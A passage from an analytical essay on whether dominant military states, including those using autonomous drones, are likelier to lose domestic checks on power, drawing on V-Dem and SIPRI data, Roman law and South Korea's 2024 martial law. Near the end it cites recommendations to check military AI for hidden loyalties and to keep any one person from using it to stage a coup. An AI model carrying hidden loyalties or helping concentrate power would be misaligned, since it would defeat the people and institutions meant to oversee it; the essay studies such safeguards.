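| Ukraine | 84 | 40% | Electoral autocracy | 0.24 |
| Saudi Arabia | 83 | 6.5% | Closed autocracy | lowest tenth |
| France | 68 | 2.0% | Liberal democracy | 0.80 |
| Japan | 62 | 1.4% | Liberal democracy | 0.73 |

Five of the ten are democracies and five are autocracies, close to the worldwide split of 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. SIPRI's figures for China, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia are estimates.

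Ten countries is a small sample, but the same comparison can be made for the 40 largest spenders on SIPRI's list. Of these, 25 (63 percent) are democracies, compared with 45 percent of all other countries. Only four are closed autocracies: China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kuwait. SIPRI lacks figures for the United Arab Emirates and North Korea, two closed autocracies that might belong in the 40, so the real difference is probably a little smaller. Rich countries also spend more on defence and are more often democratic, so wealth alone may explain the difference. Still, the list does not support the idea that strong armies and concentrated power go together.

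Only the United States is dominant in most of the world, and its military spending was 2.8 times China's in 2025, down from 3.2 times a year earlier. Its record on limiting power at home is therefore the most relevant, and that record has worsened. Its liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, and it lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. A measure of Congress's constraints on the president fell by a third, to its lowest level in more than a century.

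In a commentary in the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the boundaries between the classes arbitrary and some of the report's conclusions overstated. The report itself marks the United States and Britain as close to the boundary with liberal democracy. But the four agree that the fall in the American score was the largest in a single year in the country's history, and they attribute it mostly to declining media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive to account. V-Dem rates American elections only in years with a national election, so the November 2026 midterms may change the score again.

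The American case fits the claim that dominant states can concentrate power, but not the proposed mechanism. The president did not need an automated army, and US military spending fell that year, mainly because the United States allocated no new aid to Ukraine. Nord and colleagues find only six larger one-year falls in democracy anywhere since 2000, all in countries that do not dominate their regions: military coups in Burkina Faso, Fiji and Myanmar, two more in Thailand, and a president's seizure of extra powers in Tunisia.

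### Who needs speed at home?

Unlike an enemy army, people whom a government wants to arrest, watch or disperse rarely shoot or flee at machine speed. Police officers under attack must decide in seconds, but an officer on the spot can do so without a machine. Someone usually has hours or weeks to object to larger decisions, such as sending soldiers into a city, allowing live fire against a crowd or searching thousands of phones.

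Even in a case that looked like combat, police had time for a human decision. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of standoff and failed negotiations, the police chief approved a plan to kill him with explosives on a remote-controlled robot. It was apparently the first time American police had killed someone this way.

Courts can delay a government for months without causing any military loss. In October 2025 a federal judge blocked President Trump from deploying National Guard troops in Illinois, and on 23 December the Supreme Court let the block stand. The government had argued that federal agents needed protection from protesters. Whether or not they did, the United States risked nothing comparable to losing a battle during those ten weeks.

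The V-Dem figures suggest that weak and threatened states can maintain domestic vetoes too. One part of the score measures only checks on the executive, such as independent courts, an effective legislature and the rule of law. Estonia and Finland, which border Russia, score 0.95 and 0.96, South Korea 0.91 and Taiwan 0.89. Ghana scores 0.86 and Malawi 0.82, while the United States scores 0.75. The margins of error are wide enough that Malawi may not be ahead of the United States, but a country clearly does not need a large military budget to have a court that can stop its president.

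A veto over strikes abroad requires military slack against an enemy, while a veto over force at home requires people who are willing to refuse and a ruler who cannot easily remove them. This undermines the idea that the states best able to keep vetoes over strikes abroad are special, since nearly all states are strong enough to keep vetoes over force at home.

Civil war is an exception, because the opponent at home is an army and delay has the same military effects as it does abroad. Some domestic vetoes also affect wars abroad, as Poland's did when it blocked taxes and troops. A threatened state may also have to give up some domestic checks, even if it could keep others, such as judges reviewing arrests. Ukraine, for example, held no national elections in 2025 because it was under martial law.

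Human approval can also be cursory in states that lose little by waiting for it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), by Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley, examined more than 33,000 electronic search warrants in Utah. Judges approved 98 percent at the first request, with a median review time of three minutes. They faced no enemy, so military time pressure cannot explain the quick approvals. Many of the requests may have been sound, but an approver who agrees to nearly everything after a few minutes' review offers little protection against a government that asks for the wrong thing.

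### Small armies and unarmed citizens

A ruler needs far less military power to control his own country than to dominate others, because his own people usually have no army. Somalia's military budget in 2025 was $199 million, according to SIPRI. One percent of it would buy about 4,000 small drones at $500 each, which might terrify an unarmed city but would do little against a neighbour's armoured brigade. Such a government would still lack pilots, so software that replaced them would help it much more than it would help the United States, which has plenty of trained soldiers.

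Weak rulers have often been stopped by their own soldiers. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, 53 percent against 26 percent. They did especially well when soldiers or police changed sides, which is more likely if the crowd includes their relatives and is not shooting at them. If rulers could use drones, which have no relatives in the crowd, to replace the soldiers most likely to defect, the weakest dictatorships would probably gain most, because their armies are often the least reliable.

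Dominance does make one difference, because outsiders can sometimes reverse a seizure of power in a weak state but not in a dominant one. In January 2017 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, refused to leave after losing an election. Troops from Senegal and other West African countries crossed the border, and he went into exile two days later. This check is unreliable even in weak states, since the same regional bloc threatened Niger after its 2023 coup but did not invade. Dominant states don't face it because no coalition could invade the United States or China to restore a legislature.

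So dominant states are probably not the most likely to lose their domestic checks, but the loss would be harder to reverse there. It would also do more harm abroad, because nobody at home could restrain the world's strongest armed forces.

### Fast rules abroad, slow rules at home

The Romans tried to give one army different rules in different places. Inside the city's sacred boundary, citizens could appeal against a magistrate's punishments, and his colleague or a tribune (an official who protected ordinary citizens) could veto his acts. On campaign, a general had nearly unlimited authority over his soldiers, which he gave up when he crossed back into the city. The arrangement lasted for centuries, although nothing physically prevented a general from bringing his army across the boundary, as Sulla eventually did.

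Modern states mostly rely on law and separate organisations to keep one commander from controlling all their forces at home. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the army to enforce the law unless Congress has allowed it, and the Insurrection Act allows it in emergencies that the president largely defines for himself. Police forces answer to thousands of cities, counties and states. This division is a good protection because a president who wanted to use all of them would have to persuade many people, which would not be necessary with a single automated force.

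Engineers could fit drones with a lock like the coded locks on nuclear weapons. A drone would fire freely abroad, but within its own country's borders it would fire only after a court or a legislative committee entered a second code. The delay at home might be six hours and would seldom matter. But if the drone found its position by satellite, an enemy could send false signals that placed it over Kansas, and the lock would stop it from firing in the middle of a battle. If engineers let the drone ignore doubtful signals, someone at home could use the same exception to get around the lock.

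Giving one body the weapons and another the authority to release them avoids that problem. The Soviet Union gave a separate directorate of its defence ministry custody of most nuclear warheads, so missile troops could not use them on their own. A state could store its most autonomous weapons in the same way and issue them only for a named mission. A dominant state behind two oceans does have an advantage here, because it can keep such weapons abroad, at sea or under lock without fear of a sudden invasion. Ukraine, Israel and South Korea need theirs loaded and close to their cities.

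The custodians must also be hard to replace. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, have independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, build it to refuse illegal orders, and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Each measure needs someone to enforce it against the head of government.

In 2024, South Korea's legislature came close to being unable to vote down martial law. Late on 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted 190 to 0 to end it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. The constitution let the Assembly cancel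 martial law but did not require its approval beforehand, so the lawmakers were on the loop rather than in it. They succeeded because they voted before the soldiers, who were slow to obey, could stop them. If machines had sealed the building in ten minutes, the lawmakers would have had the same chance only if a rule had required the Assembly's consent before any deployment and a lock had enforced that rule.
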